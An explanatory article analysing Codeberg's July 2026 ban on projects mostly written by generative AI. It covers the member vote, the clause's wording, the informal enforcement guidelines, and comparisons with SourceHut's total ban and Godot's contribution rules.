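# Codeberg's ban on "mostly" AI-generated projects: what the rule means and how it can be enforced

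## Codeberg, the July 2026 vote and the wording of the rule

Codeberg, a website run by the Berlin nonprofit association Codeberg e.V., hosts free and open-source software, which is licensed for anyone to use, study, change and share. In July 2026 the association's members voted to add a clause to the Terms of Use prohibiting projects that mostly consist of code written by generative AI tools. The clause gives no figure for "mostly", and Codeberg intends to interpret it case by case.

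### Repositories, forges and coding agents

Programmers keep a project's files in a repository, which also holds the history of every change to those files. They usually use Git, software that records each change as a commit containing the altered lines, a date, an author's name and a short message describing the change. Git itself does not establish whether the author typed the lines, copied them or had a program generate them.

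A forge is a website that hosts repositories and provides tools for collaborating on them. Users report bugs in an issue tracker and propose changes through pull requests, which maintainers discuss and then accept or refuse. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is the best-known forge. Many forges also offer CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery), which automatically builds, tests and packages the program for release on the host's machines after each change. Every run takes processor time, and the packages take up disk space, so a project that changes many times a day can be expensive to host even if nobody uses it.

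Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that generate text, including program code. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, uses an LLM to edit files, run commands and make commits on a user's instruction. Some programmers read every line that an agent produces. Others practise vibe coding, which means prompting an LLM to make software and reading little or none of the code.

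### Codeberg and its members

The "e.V." in the association's name marks it as a registered association under German law. In 2021, Codeberg's imprint, the ownership notice that German websites must carry, listed it as a tax-exempt nonprofit. Its income comes from donations and membership fees, according to Codeberg's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and the members decide on the budget once a year. Most services run on the association's own hardware in a rented facility in Berlin, where another volunteer association provides the network and rack space. The forge software is Forgejo, a free program that anyone can install on their own server. Codeberg recommends it to people who need private hosting for commercial work.

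Anyone can open a Codeberg account for free. Membership of the association is separate and optional, and gives members the right to vote. The Terms of Use therefore bind many people who cannot vote on changes to them.

Codeberg has never accepted all code. Public repositories need a free licence, with occasional exceptions for old projects. People who contribute to free software may keep up to 100 MB of private material, though Codeberg describes this limit as imprecise and mostly evaluates it case by case. Anyone who expects to use more than 750 MiB of Git storage, more than 1.5 GiB of packages and attachments, or a large amount of CI/CD should ask first, and nobody can buy an exemption. Codeberg also stopped users from setting up automatic copies of repositories hosted elsewhere, because people who tried the site and left did not delete the copies, which kept using disk space and traffic.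 The 2026 clause restricts how code is made, whereas these older rules concern a project's licence, purpose or size.

### The vote of July 2026

Voting lasted 14 days and closed on 22 July 2026. Codeberg reported in a blog post the next day that 358 members had voted for the clause and 144 against, with 14 abstentions, on a turnout of around 50% of active members.

Open Source For You's *Codeberg Bans AI-Generated Repositories To Protect Open-Source Commons* (2026) reported a 71% majority for the clause. That is the share of yes votes among the 502 members who voted yes or no. Including abstentions, there were 516 ballots, of which 69% were yes votes. The 50% turnout implies a little over 1,000 active members, of whom roughly 35% voted for the clause.

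A companion motion, passed in the same round, commits Codeberg never to use the code or data of its projects and users to train generative AI. It's FOSS's *Codeberg Has Drawn a Hard Line on Use of AI* described this as turning an existing privacy stance into formal policy, and OMG! Ubuntu (2026) remarked that Codeberg had never been likely to do such training. The motion binds only Codeberg, not outside companies whose crawlers collect code from the site. Codeberg called the vote on AI-written projects the more controversial of the two.

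The same assembly also approved a ban on cryptocurrency-related projects, and some outlets reported the two bans as one story, as in Slashdot's *Codeberg Bans Cryptocurrency and LLM-Generated Code Projects* (2026). The bans are in separate clauses. Codeberg lists cryptocurrency projects under content that harms its reputation, but it doesn't give that reason for the AI clause.

### The wording, part by part

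The "mostly" clause is item 7 in § 2 (1) of the Terms of Use, which lists the rules on what users may host. Its first sentence bars users from sharing projects that "mostly consist of code written by" generative AI tools, and its second gives two reasons for the ban. Borisov reproduces both sentences in full in *Codeberg Git Hosting Platform Bans Projects Mostly Written by Generative AI*.

The rule applies to whole projects, so a single commit, file or pull request cannot break it unless it makes the project mostly AI-generated. After the vote, one programmer worried about having to check every incoming pull request for vibe-coded work to avoid a ban. The wording does not require that, and Codeberg's informal guidelines add that maintainers who accept the occasional LLM-generated contribution are unlikely to be affected. But the clause does not define "project". A program may be spread over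 several repositories, and a repository may hold several programs, so the same code could be allowed or banned depending on what counts as the project.

In ordinary English, "mostly consist" means more than half. The clause does not specify what to count. Lines, files, commits and working features are all possible, and they can give different results for the same program. "Consist" refers to a project's present content, regardless of how recent work was done. Suppose a team wrote 50,000 lines by hand over ten years and now adds all new code through a coding agent. Counted by lines, that project stays within the rule until the agent has written more than half of the surviving code.

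Read literally, the clause also covers only code, so it does not apply to AI-written documentation. A repository that holds the text of a manual and a short AI-written script to format it does not mostly consist of AI-written code.

Most of the later dispute is about the phrase "written by". It makes the test depend on who or what wrote the code, regardless of whether the owner has read, understood or tested it, or maintained it for a year. Borisov pointed out that there is no exception for code that a human has since reviewed. The phrase is less clear where a person has substantially rewritten an LLM's draft, or where an LLM has reworked code that a person wrote first.

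The clause names Claude and OpenAI Codex only as examples, since it introduces them with the words "including services such as". It also covers other companies' coding agents, and it covers an LLM that a programmer runs at home, because the general term is "tools" and online services are only one kind.

The second sentence gives two reasons, which are that such projects have an "unclear copyright status" and "little safeguards" against harmful code. It refers to items 1 and 3 of the same list for copyright, and to item 5 for harmful code. Item 1 requires public content to carry a licence for free software, free hardware or free cultural works. This is relevant because only someone who holds the rights in a piece of code can license it, and it is often uncertain who, if anyone, holds the rights in an LLM's output.

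Grammatically, these are reasons for the prohibition and do not limit it. The second sentence attributes both defects to "such projects" as a class. An owner who proved that the code copied nobody's work and paid for a security audit would have addressed both reasons but would still breach the first sentence. Codeberg could choose to be lenient, but the text does not require this.

Codeberg's announcement emphasizes server costs and the decline of collaboration between programmers. Item 7 does not mention server costs or storage, so it gives moderators no explicit grounds for removing a project that uses too much storage.

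### What the clause leaves out

The rule sets no percentage and no procedure for deciding whether a project is "mostly" AI-generated. Neither the rule nor the announcement gives a starting date, although Codeberg told readers not to expect mass deletions within days and told owners of unwelcome projects that they need not move right away. The rule also has no exemption for code already on the site. The informal guidelines treat "a significant pre-LLM history" as a sign that a project is probably safe, but they are in a blog post, not in the Terms.

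The clause makes no exception for reviewed code, and this has caused the most confusion. It covers a program written mostly by an agent even if a programmer has checked every line. Open Source For You wrongly told its readers that the ban applies to repositories of AI-generated code "lacking human oversight", words that do not appear in the clause. The error is understandable because Codeberg's announcement says the change prohibits "vibe-coded projects", and the ballot had a similar heading. Vibe coding commonly implies that nobody has read the code properly.

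Members therefore voted on a text that sets out a wider rule than its heading suggested. The ballot offered only agreement, disagreement or abstention, so it is unknown how many of the 358 had the narrower rule in mind.

### How the members adopted it

Codeberg keeps its Terms of Use in a public repository, so the proposal took the form of a pull request, number 1253. The blogger マリウス dates it to 29 June 2026 in *I Regret Migrating to Codeberg*. The 14-day voting period closed on 22 July, so it must have opened around 8 July, a little over a week after the proposal.

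The annual assembly took place in between. Codeberg describes the procedure as live discussion followed by a later vote, but one member who took part recalls only a short presentation of each proposal and a few minutes of questions, which could only clarify the text because it was already final. The member had wanted to know whether AI-generated code on the site was really adding to the server load, but phrased the question badly and got an answer about crawlers. Members then received an email with a link and an anonymous voting token. Under the heading "Disallow vibe-coded projects", it asked whether they accepted the changes in the pull request. The member did not know how many of the other members had attended the meeting and how many had only received the email.

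This is one member's recollection, and people on the losing side of a vote often find the debate too short. The member did not say how they voted. But the account is specific and fits the finished text, since a longer discussion in which members could amend the draft would probably have produced at least one attempt to define "mostly".

Users who were not members had a different complaint. マリウス learned of the change from a banner at the top of the site when it was already settled. He would have preferred to see the banner while the matter was still open, with a link to a discussion or a poll. He has no AI-written projects and concedes that an assembly vote is more process than most platforms offer. When other users asked questions on the pull request after the result, Codeberg closed the thread and sent them to a chat room.

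The software developer and YouTuber Theo Browne had recently moved to Codeberg, donated thousands of dollars and urged his viewers to follow. *Codeberg bans vibe-coded projects and Theo regrets donating* summarises his video, in which he complained that the members had deliberated in a forum closed to everyone else, so the public saw only the pull request and summaries after the fact. Codeberg replied that volunteers run the site and have no capacity to publish ongoing discussions, and that anyone who wants influence can join for about $12 a year. A member of the Presidium, one of the association's governing bodies, compared the closed forum to a lawmaker's unfinished bill, which the public cannot read either. Browne thought this was a poor comparison for an organisation devoted to openness, and pointed to the Linux kernel, whose developers argue on public mailing lists.

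None of these critics claims that Codeberg broke its own rules. Armin Ronacher, who created the Flask web framework, grants that Codeberg is entirely within its rights, but he objects that a majority vote cannot show that a decision is good for the people who already depend on the site. He would rather have a host that is "predictable and reasonably neutral" than a democratic one, and he thinks a democratic host without a clear constitution can be less predictable and less neutral than a corporation. Pointing to the price of membership is a fair reply to people who want a vote, but it does not help a user who did not know that a vote was coming. Codeberg evidently could have told everyone, since it used the banner once the result was in.

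Codeberg may be able to make the clause more precise without another assembly. A commenter on the cryptocurrency proposal, pull request 1254, asked for clearer wording. The proposal's author, who has owner status in Codeberg's repository, replied that the text had to stay as it was because it had gone out for voting, but that the Presidium or the Board could make "small clarifications" afterwards. *Codeberg Bans Cryptocurrency Projects*, from traeai, reproduces the thread. If the same practice holds for the AI clause, those bodies could add a sentence on what counts as a project, or on code that a person has rewritten. A fixed percentage or an exemption for reviewed code would be harder to justify as a small clarification, because either would change which projects the members had voted to exclude.

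## Codeberg's position: a broad rule applied case by case

Codeberg explained the "mostly" clause the day after voting closed, in a blog post titled *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* (FLOSS stands for free/libre and open-source software). The post gives the association's reasons and lists the kinds of project that moderators will probably leave alone, tolerate or no longer want. These lists are more lenient than the clause towards some projects and stricter towards others.

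### Donated money and expensive drives

Codeberg has very few paid staff. An earlier letter to members reported "immense growth" over a few months and listed a second part-time employee among the highlights. Hardware has also become much more expensive. A type of drive that cost Codeberg €700 some years ago cost €3,700 by July 2026 and was often out of stock. The association blames this on the training and running of LLMs.

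Codeberg complains that some AI-written projects use far more of this hardware than their audience justifies. One developer with a coding agent can generate as much activity as a large team, through constant code changes, heavy automatic testing and frequent releases of large files. According to Codeberg, some projects with a single developer and "virtually no users" consume at least as much as its largest community projects. It calls them "ghost projects" and doesn't think its donors should pay for them.

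Some users agreed. On Lemmy, a network of discussion sites, spartanatreyu argued that throwaway programs get little from a forge because nobody else works on them, and that their owners could keep them in ordinary cloud storage. People who develop one program intensively with an agent tend to want more powerful CI/CD machines than a community forge can provide, so they would do better to run their own. Another participant thought that a host cannot plan capacity for generated code because, unlike with hand-written code, it cannot estimate how fast the code will grow.

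Codeberg did not publish how many ghost projects it hosts or how much of its storage and CI/CD they use. The member who tried to ask about this at the assembly got an answer about crawlers. Without these figures, nobody outside the association can tell how much space or money the ban would save.

Much of the post is about crawler traffic and drive prices, which the clause cannot reduce. AI companies' crawlers try to read every page on the site, including every version of every file, and these requests trigger resource-intensive database queries. Crawlers collect hand-written code too, so removing AI-written projects would not keep them away. Removing those projects would not lower drive prices either, but high prices do strengthen the argument against storing large projects that nobody uses.

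### A place for people to work together

Codeberg's other main argument, which would apply even if storage were free, is that free software develops when people share code and learn from one another, and that even a very small tool can start a collaboration. Someone who can generate a program in an afternoon has less reason to look for an existing one and improve it. The result is a growing amount of public code that nobody maintains.

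Codeberg describes a vicious cycle. Maintainers spend more time reviewing low-effort generated contributions. Contributors become suspicious of each other, and some wrongly accuse others of using an LLM. Collaboration then takes more work and is less rewarding, so more people generate their own software instead of joining a project. Codeberg wants to reserve its limited resources for people who work together rather than store single-use programs "that no one else will ever look at".

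The decision did not surprise the programmer Lalit Maganti. In *GitHub has alternatives, but no replacement* (2026), he writes that Codeberg has always presented itself as a mission-driven alternative to GitHub, never as neutral infrastructure. He thinks many of the disappointed users wanted a universal replacement for GitHub, which Codeberg had not offered to be.

The argument about collaboration does not fit the clause exactly. Plenty of hand-written free software also has one developer and few users, and programmers abandoned side projects long before LLMs existed. The clause allows these projects but prohibits an agent-built program that has attracted users and volunteers, even though that is the kind of collaboration Codeberg wants to encourage. The vicious cycle is plausible, but Codeberg offers it as its own observation, without figures.

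### The informal guidelines

The post ends with what Codeberg calls "early, but informal guidelines", which sort projects into three groups. Codeberg considers it unlikely that the new rule will affect:

- projects with an active community that cares about the software and maintains it;
- projects with "a significant pre-LLM history";
- maintainers who accepted LLM-generated contributions from other people, knowingly or not, as long as the project does not otherwise involve heavy use of LLMs.

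Codeberg discourages the next group but will probably tolerate it in practice:

- side projects and experiments that use few resources;
- specific tools and custom scripts that would be unlikely to find a community even if a person had written them.

The last group might no longer be welcome, although the owners need not move right away:

- projects that LLM agents create autonomously;
- projects that people write and maintain with heavy use of LLMs;
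- projects that use significantly more resources, such as storage or CI/CD, than the people involved could have created by hand;
- projects with heavy ties to the LLM ecosystem, such as LLM-written tools that make LLMs easier to use;
- users who send LLM contributions to projects whose own policies forbid them.

Codeberg compares the mostly AI-generated projects it tolerates to private repositories, which it also discourages. The comparison is loose, because the Terms of Use expressly allow some private repositories, while the "mostly" clause has no exception for small scripts.

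The guideline on resources is also difficult to apply to CI/CD. Moderators can estimate how much code two people could write in a year, but a few lines of configuration can start nightly builds for eight platforms, or 2,920 builds a year. A person can write those lines as easily as an agent can. For storage and CI/CD, moderators will probably ask whether a project's use is reasonable for its number of developers and users.

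### Four invented repositories

The table applies the clause and the guidelines to four imaginary projects.

| Repository | The clause, read literally | Guidelines in its favour | Guidelines against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a library begun in 2012, whose maintainer now uses Claude Code every day | Allowed until the agent has written most of the present code | Pre-LLM history; an active community, if it has one | Heavy use of LLMs |
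| B: a new app that an agent built, with one developer, no users and nightly builds for eight platforms | Prohibited | None | Heavy use of LLMs; excessive resource use; autonomous creation, if the developer gave little direction |
| C: a 300-line script for renaming photos, written by Codex | Prohibited | Few resources; unlikely to find a community anyway | Heavy use of LLMs |
| D: an LLM-written tool for storing and reusing prompts | Prohibited | Few resources, if it stays small; an active community, if it attracts one | Ties to the LLM ecosystem; heavy use of LLMs |

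Repository A is on both the safe list and the unwelcome list. It has more than a decade of history from before coding agents, but its maintainer now relies heavily on an LLM to write and maintain it. The guideline about accepting LLM-generated contributions does not help, because it covers code from other people and excludes projects that otherwise rely heavily on LLMs. Codeberg does not say whether history or present practice matters more, so a moderator could cite the post either to keep A or to remove it.

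Codeberg's reasons suggest that A would stay, because the association wants to host established libraries with users, and A's resource use may not have changed. As the agent replaces old code, A will eventually exceed the clause's limit, but it will always have its pre-LLM history, which matters under the other text.

The outcome for B is easy to predict because every relevant guideline counts against it. If the owner switched off the nightly builds and deleted the old release files, the clause would still prohibit the project, since an agent wrote all the code. But B would then be a side project that uses few resources, which Codeberg says it will probably tolerate.

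C is in the same legal position as B but can expect much better treatment. A 300-line script takes up perhaps 10 kilobytes, and nobody would expect a community to form around it, so its owner can reasonably leave it on Codeberg. Still, Codeberg has only said that it will probably tolerate such scripts, and the Terms give the owner no right to keep one there if a moderator decides otherwise.

D could be as small as C and as cheap to host, but it is for using LLMs, and Codeberg names such tools as an example of what may be unwelcome. This guideline follows from the association's belief that LLMs endanger free software as a whole, since neither storage costs nor authorship can explain why a prompt manager is worse than a photo renamer. If volunteers started maintaining D, it would also qualify for the safe list, and Codeberg has not explained which guideline would then take priority.

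### From authorship to community, history and resources

The clause depends on who or what wrote most of the code. Under the guidelines, moderators also consider whether people maintain the project together, how old it is and how much it costs to host, so a project can be entirely AI-written and still be safe in practice, as C probably is.

In other cases the guidelines are stricter than the clause. As long as people's code makes up most of A, the clause does not prohibit it, however heavily the maintainer uses an agent. A hand-written program for chatting with LLMs could be unwelcome under the guidelines because of its heavy ties to the LLM ecosystem, but the clause does not prohibit it because it contains no AI-written code. The guidelines also address people who ignore the policy of somebody else's project when contributing to it, whereas the clause covers only the sharing of projects.

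This matters because the members voted on the clause but not on the guidelines. Moderators who tolerate C are choosing not to enforce a rule, which any host may do. To remove the hand-written chat program, they would need another rule, because the phrase "might no longer be welcome" in a blog post does not amend the Terms. In some cases, they could cite a project's size. Codeberg announced a storage quota in October 2024 to leave more resources for free-software projects, and a quota applies regardless of who wrote the code.

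### Arguments for and against an open standard

A small association has good reasons to avoid a precise limit. A limit of 50% of lines would require some way to count AI-generated lines, and owners close to it could add hand-written filler or hide what their agents had done. Under such a limit, C would also rank as worse than a huge, idle project in which an agent had written 49% of the code. Codeberg told users it could not give an easy answer, and plans to work out how to apply the rule from cases like those in its lists.

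A broad rule also reduces arguments over removals. Two people in the Lemmy discussion accepted that Codeberg would not catch every vibe-coded project but liked that moderators would have a rule to point to when they removed one. One participant in *Codeberg new LLM policy*, a discussion on a forum for the Zig programming language, suspected that a few AI-written projects were straining the servers and that Codeberg wanted a reason to remove them. A member of the association wrote there that full enforcement was impossible but that the rule was still an important signal to potential users. Another participant thought the policy alone would keep most such projects away.

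Other hosts also use open-ended standards. Under its synthetic media policy, GitHub examines a project in context, and may consider its configuration, marketing, documentation, links to other sites and the support its maintainers give. But GitHub uses these facts to judge whether the project is likely to further a use the policy prohibits, whereas a project's age and popularity at Codeberg are not evidence of who wrote its code. GitHub's policy is therefore a good precedent for judging projects in context, but a weaker one for deciding cases on factors that the rule does not mention.

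The main objection is that users cannot predict what will happen to them. Ronacher (2026) argues in *Codeberg Divides* that the rule leaves too much of the policy to moderators and community norms. A commenter in the Lemmy discussion called the rule ill-defined and its consequences "quite extreme", and worried that people with enough incentive could abuse it. The post describes no procedure for notice or appeal.

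Removal could harm a project even though Git makes it easy to copy code. Maganti points out that a project on a self-hosted forge loses casual contributors, because each must create another account and learn how the forge works before reporting even a small bug. A maintainer choosing a host wants to know the risk of removal before contributors get used to it and other sites link to the project there.

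The vagueness is mainly a problem for owners of projects like A and D. B's owner should expect trouble, and C's owner can stop worrying. Projects like A are probably common, since Codeberg acknowledged that many developers have adopted LLMs and that some of them rarely code by hand any more. Codeberg could remove much of this uncertainty, without setting a percentage, by stating whether a long pre-LLM history outweighs present use of an agent.

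### What Codeberg promised about enforcement

Codeberg made three limited promises about enforcement. It said there would be no mass deletion "within days", which limits the speed of enforcement but not its eventual extent. It said moderators would not start by drawing up an exhaustive list of repositories to remove, but it did not rule out making one later. It also said it would not spend "significant" time or resources on scanning the site automatically, so some scanning remains possible.

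Codeberg's largest scan for abusive content led it to remove 15% of all issues on the site as spam within a few days (Codeberg, 2023). It had also removed some repositories of pirated material with extreme traffic or storage demands. Moderators can usually recognise a casino advertisement on sight, but to apply the "mostly" clause they would have to find out how someone produced a program that may look entirely normal.

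Without systematic scanning, moderators will probably learn of AI-written projects from other users or from server load. Participants in the Zig discussion expected Codeberg to act on reports, and only against major offenders. B would be easy to notice because of its builds. C would probably go unnoticed for years. Moderators might learn of A only because somebody who disliked its maintainer's use of Claude Code reported it, in which case enforcement would depend partly on personal conflicts between users.

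Codeberg's condition for leniency toward side projects is low resource use, whereas It's FOSS wrote that the leniency for small projects lasts as long as they "don't draw much attention". The two conditions may have much the same effect if moderators mostly act on reports.

### What has happened since July 2026

As of early December 2026, there is no public report of Codeberg removing a project under the "mostly" clause or warning an owner about one. There is also no public sign that it has revised the guidelines or explained how it decided a case. It is therefore almost as unclear how the rule will apply in practice as it was the day after the vote.

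The lack of reports is only weak evidence that Codeberg has done nothing. Moderators may have written to owners privately, and some owners may have left without being asked. The owner of an abandoned app might not notice its removal. But the vote attracted a lot of attention, so removing a well-known project would probably have led to a public complaint. Most likely, enforcement has been light or has so far affected only obscure projects.

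The best-known departure is Helium's. *Helium drops Codeberg after the platform bans LLM projects and crypto* (Sudhanshu K, 22 August 2026) reported that the web browser project had removed its mirrors from the site. A mirror is a copy of a repository whose main version is elsewhere, so Helium did not have to move its development. The report mentions both bans, and it is unclear how much either influenced the decision. There is no indication that Codeberg asked Helium to leave.

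The blogger マリウス also planned to look into running his own public Git host, but he objected more strongly to the cryptocurrency ban than to the AI clause. So neither case is clear evidence that the AI clause alone drives projects away.

Other projects have arrived since the vote. In *Haskell on Codeberg*, a thread on the Haskell programming language's forum, a user announced a shared Codeberg organisation for projects that want to leave GitHub, which the user called increasingly unstable. GHCup, a widely used installer for Haskell's tools, and its graphical version both moved there. The user warned that Codeberg did not suit every project because it had "a policy against LLMs", which describes a much stricter rule than the one the members passed. Ronacher had expected something similar in July, when he assumed that the community would make some maintainers unwelcome even if their projects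 complied with the Terms.

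## The case for banning all AI-written code

A ban on all AI-written code would spare Codeberg the work of deciding what "mostly" means. Ronacher made this point two days after the vote closed, saying that "if anything a harsher line would probably be preferable." He thinks a host that wants no LLM involvement should say so openly, and one that objects only to spam and excessive resource use should write rules about those. He objected that the actual rule left people like him guessing, but he was not asking for a ban. He believes free software should welcome LLMs that people use well, because they can take power away from large corporations.

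Ronacher says he could not assign authorship percentages to his recent projects. He could easily say whether he had used an agent on them, though. Under a total ban, owners would be able to tell whether their own projects were allowed without measuring how much of the code AI wrote, and could choose another host before a dispute arose.

### What SourceHut prohibits

SourceHut, a code-hosting service run by a Dutch company, had been considering limits on LLMs for some time when Codeberg announced its own. In August 2026 SourceHut discussed the idea with its users, and the following week its staff decided on a much stricter rule. It published the decision on 27 August as *Changes to SourceHut's terms of service regarding LLMs*. Users had no vote, although the company reported strong support among them for some restriction.

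Since 10 September, new projects on SourceHut may not include "original content written with or which facilitates the use of" LLMs or other generative AI. "Written with" is wider than Codeberg's "written by" because it covers code that a person wrote with an LLM's help. SourceHut also applies the rule to artwork, bug reports and emails. The words "which facilitates" extend the ban to software that has generative AI features or directly enables people to use generative AI, even if a person wrote every line.

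The word "original" allows copies of software developed elsewhere. SourceHut's example is the Linux kernel, which has a liberal policy on LLMs. A kernel programmer may keep a personal copy on SourceHut and prepare patches there. A team that maintains one part of the kernel may also host its work there if its own policy agrees with SourceHut's. Neither has to worry about AI-assisted code in the rest of Linux, but SourceHut would not be suitable for the main Linux repository.

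People may also use LLMs privately to review their work, answer questions or look for security flaws, as long as they write the code themselves. SourceHut discourages this but does not prohibit it.

Projects that were already on SourceHut may keep their AI-assisted code if they adopt a matching policy for future work. SourceHut promises not to enforce the rule retroactively, and says it will act against users who shame or harass people for having used AI. Owners who want to keep using AI must move their projects elsewhere. They have no fixed deadline but should have a workable plan "as soon as possible", and SourceHut offers to help. It suggests Forgejo for people who want to run their own forge, and mentions GitHub as an option for projects that support AI use.

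SourceHut had already excluded a whole category of software. In *SourceHut terms of service updates, cryptocurrency-related projects to be removed*, its founder, Drew DeVault (2022), announced a ban on cryptocurrency and blockchain projects because of their association with fraud and high-risk investments. That ban is easier to apply than one on AI-written code, because a moderator can usually tell from a program's description that it handles cryptocurrency, while an AI-assisted program may look like any other.

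### From "how much?" to "any?"

A Codeberg moderator who learns that an agent wrote a program's network code still has to work out how much of the whole program that is. At SourceHut, a single new function from an agent breaks the rule, so once the owner admits to using one, moderators don't need to measure the agent's share.

The two hosts also treat old code differently. For example, two libraries might have been on SourceHut before September. An agent wrote 90% of the first, but its owner now writes everything by hand. The second is 99% hand-written, but its owner still uses an agent for small additions. SourceHut would let the first stay and require the second to leave, because for projects it already hosts, it mainly regulates how people work from now on. Codeberg would exclude the first and allow the second, because its clause depends on what the project consists of now.

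A moderator can confirm that someone used an LLM if the owner admits it, but cannot establish from the code that nobody did. SourceHut relies on an honour system, as it does when it gives free service to people who say they cannot pay. It will not use automated tools to detect AI use or go out of its way to find covert use. If it discovers that a user has lied about using AI, it will suspend the account. An owner who is open about breaking the rule can expect "patience and understanding" and time to move.

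Honest users therefore have little to fear, while dishonest ones who use LLMs sparingly will probably go undetected. Someone who copies one function from a chatbot leaves little trace, whereas a developer whose agent makes hundreds of commits a day is likely to attract attention. A total ban is thus easiest to enforce against heavily AI-written projects, which Codeberg's clause also covers, and hardest to enforce against light users, whom only a total ban would exclude.

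A total ban also makes it harder for wrongly accused owners to defend themselves. If Codeberg suspected that a project was mostly AI-generated, its owner could point to ten years of commits from before coding agents existed, but no commit history can show that a programmer never asked a chatbot for a function. Codeberg has already complained that people wrongly accuse each other of using LLMs, and a total ban could make this worse unless moderators refuse to act on suspicion alone. SourceHut's presumption of good faith suggests that they would refuse.

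Maintainers depend on contributors' honesty as well, because they can forbid LLM use but can't watch anyone write a patch. In its guidelines, Codeberg reassures maintainers who accept the occasional LLM-generated contribution. SourceHut has given no such general assurance, though a maintainer deceived by a contributor has not lied to anyone and should not be suspended.

A total ban makes it clearer to users what the host wants, but moderators still have discretion and users gain no stronger right to stay. SourceHut will evaluate possible violations case by case and is open to making exceptions. Its general terms, as of April 2026, also allowed it to disable any account without notice and for any reason.

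As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported a suspension or removal under the new rule. In mid-November, the homepage of SourceHut (2026) still showed the August announcement as the latest blog post. A host that does not look for violations will find few, so the lack of news is weak evidence of how many users comply.

### The same four repositories on SourceHut

The table compares how the two hosts would probably treat the four imaginary repositories.

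| Repository | Codeberg | SourceHut |
|---|---|---|
| A: a library begun in 2012, whose maintainer now uses Claude Code every day | Allowed by the clause for now; the guidelines point both ways | Must leave, unless the maintainer stops using the agent to write code |
| B: an agent-built app with no users and heavy builds | Prohibited; probably tolerated only if it becomes much smaller | Prohibited at any size |
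| C: a 300-line script written by Codex | Prohibited, but probably tolerated | Prohibited, unless SourceHut makes an exception |
| D: an LLM-written tool for storing prompts | Prohibited; possibly unwelcome even if it is small | Prohibited both as AI-written code and as a tool for using LLMs |

The SourceHut result for A assumes that SourceHut hosted the library before September, because it promised leniency only to projects it already hosted. If the maintainer tried to move the library there now, the AI-written parts would break the rule on a literal reading, even if all future work were done by hand.

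A's maintainer gains the most certainty from a total ban. On SourceHut, the maintainer knows they must either stop using the agent or move the library elsewhere. The prompt manager's owner also gets a clearer answer, because SourceHut's objection to AI tools is in its terms, while Codeberg's is only in a blog post.

But a total ban achieves this clarity by leaving out the facts that Codeberg cares about. Under SourceHut's rule, A's users and long history don't matter, and neither does the low cost of storing C. If Codeberg copied the rule, it would have to turn away established projects of the kind it wants to host. Ronacher would prefer a harsher line if Codeberg wanted "no LLM involvement", but it does not appear to want that, since its guidelines leave room for some LLM-generated contributions.

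### Godot's limit on "substantial" code

Godot, a free game engine, took an intermediate position at the end of June 2026, when it announced that contributors may not use AI to generate "substantial pieces of code". They may use it for menial things, such as code completion, search patterns, or find and replace. If they use AI to write code, they must disclose it in the pull request. Vibe coding or using autonomous agents still leads to an automatic ban from the project's repository. Contributors also may not send maintainers AI-generated messages, but they may use machine translation for text they wrote themselves.

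"Substantial" is no more exact than "mostly", but it causes less trouble because a maintainer applies it to one proposed change, which somebody has to read anyway. In mid-July, Godot's *Pull request rules and guidelines* still had the older, milder wording on AI, but it already required contributors to submit only code that they understood and could explain to a maintainer, and to disclose which parts they had not fully written themselves.

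If a pull request adds 80 lines, the maintainer can ask why a function opens the same file twice, how the contributor tested it and whether an LLM helped. If the answers are poor, the maintainer can decline the change without proving who wrote it. The contributor loses one proposal and can still use the code in a personal copy of the engine.

Unlike a project's maintainers, a host's moderators do not approve code before users publish it, and they may not know the programming language or what the program is for. Owners have not asked them to adopt or maintain the code, so they have less reason to demand an explanation of each function. They also need better evidence than a maintainer needs to decline an 80-line contribution, because enforcing the rule may mean removing years of work from the site, along with its bug reports and discussions.

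Godot's reasons also depend on a relationship with contributors that a host doesn't have with its users. Godot's reviewers are short of time, and many find the work rewarding because they are teaching someone who may later become a maintainer. An LLM doesn't learn from their comments in this way. Godot also wants contributors who can take responsibility for their code and fix it later. To protect reviewers' time, it decided that anyone with three or fewer accepted pull requests, whether or not they use AI, must get permission before adding a feature or significantly restructuring code.

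In *Changes to Godot Contribution Policies*, a thread on the engine's forum, one user thought a complete ban would be impossible to enforce because nobody could reliably tell which code was AI-generated. Another replied, in effect, that detection did not matter much because the policy was meant to develop people. That answer works for a project that trains its future maintainers, but it would not help a Codeberg moderator decide whether a stranger's repository can stay.

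Despite its advantages, Godot relies on contributors to be honest about using AI. Outlook Respawn's *Godot Draws Clear Line on AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026) reported that over two release cycles the project accepted about 3,700 pull requests, of which 47, or roughly 1.27%, had AI disclosures. Some of those 47 were experiments by Rémi Verschelde, a veteran maintainer. The count leaves out rejected changes and any AI use that contributors hid, so it does not show how common AI assistance was. Verschelde said that maintainers trust disclosed AI code less and examine it more closely, which is sensible but gives contributors a reason not to disclose it.

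In April 2026 the project added a note to its contribution guide asking AI agents to identify themselves. The note is in a part of the file that people do not normally see. The contributor StarryWorm (2026), who proposed it in *Add self-disclosure for AI bots*, most wanted to avoid accusing humans of being AI, and conceded that deceitful agents would probably never get caught.

A total ban by an individual project has not ended violations either. Zig, a programming language project, had a "strict no LLM / no AI policy" while it was on GitHub, and linked to three violations when it announced its move to Codeberg. It partly blamed GitHub for promoting a feature that files bug reports with Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant. Projects with such policies may therefore benefit from a host that offers no AI tools, whether or not the host polices its users' code. SourceHut advertises on its homepage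 that it offers none.

### Careful users

The main objection to a total ban is that it excludes programmers who check and test every line an LLM writes, along with those who read none of it. In *Goodbye SourceHut*, Tim Hårek announced that he was leaving the site after recommending it for years. He uses LLMs for grunt work on his projects, proofreading his prose and planning migrations, and does not intend to stop.

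Hårek accepted that the new terms allowed some of this. Planning a migration looks like permitted private use, while grunt work would break the rule if the LLM wrote any of the code. But he did not want to "second-guess where the line is every time I push something". His case weakens the argument that a total ban is clear. Users no longer have to estimate a percentage, but they must separate help with writing code from help with thinking about it. SourceHut has not explained, for example, whether a programmer may type in a corrected line that a chatbot displayed while reviewing a function.

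SourceHut grants that LLMs, used carefully, have found real bugs, including security bugs, and that free software has become more robust as a result. Like Codeberg, it complains that vibe-coded projects tend to waste machine time and can cause outages, but it describes its rationale as "more about politics and ethics than anything else". It argues that AI companies took free software without respecting its licences and now charge people for code derived from it. It also objects to people using LLMs to rewrite programs and escape copyleft, the licence condition that modified versions must remain free, and cites the chardet library as an example. Its biggest concern is the effect of AI's electricity use on the climate.

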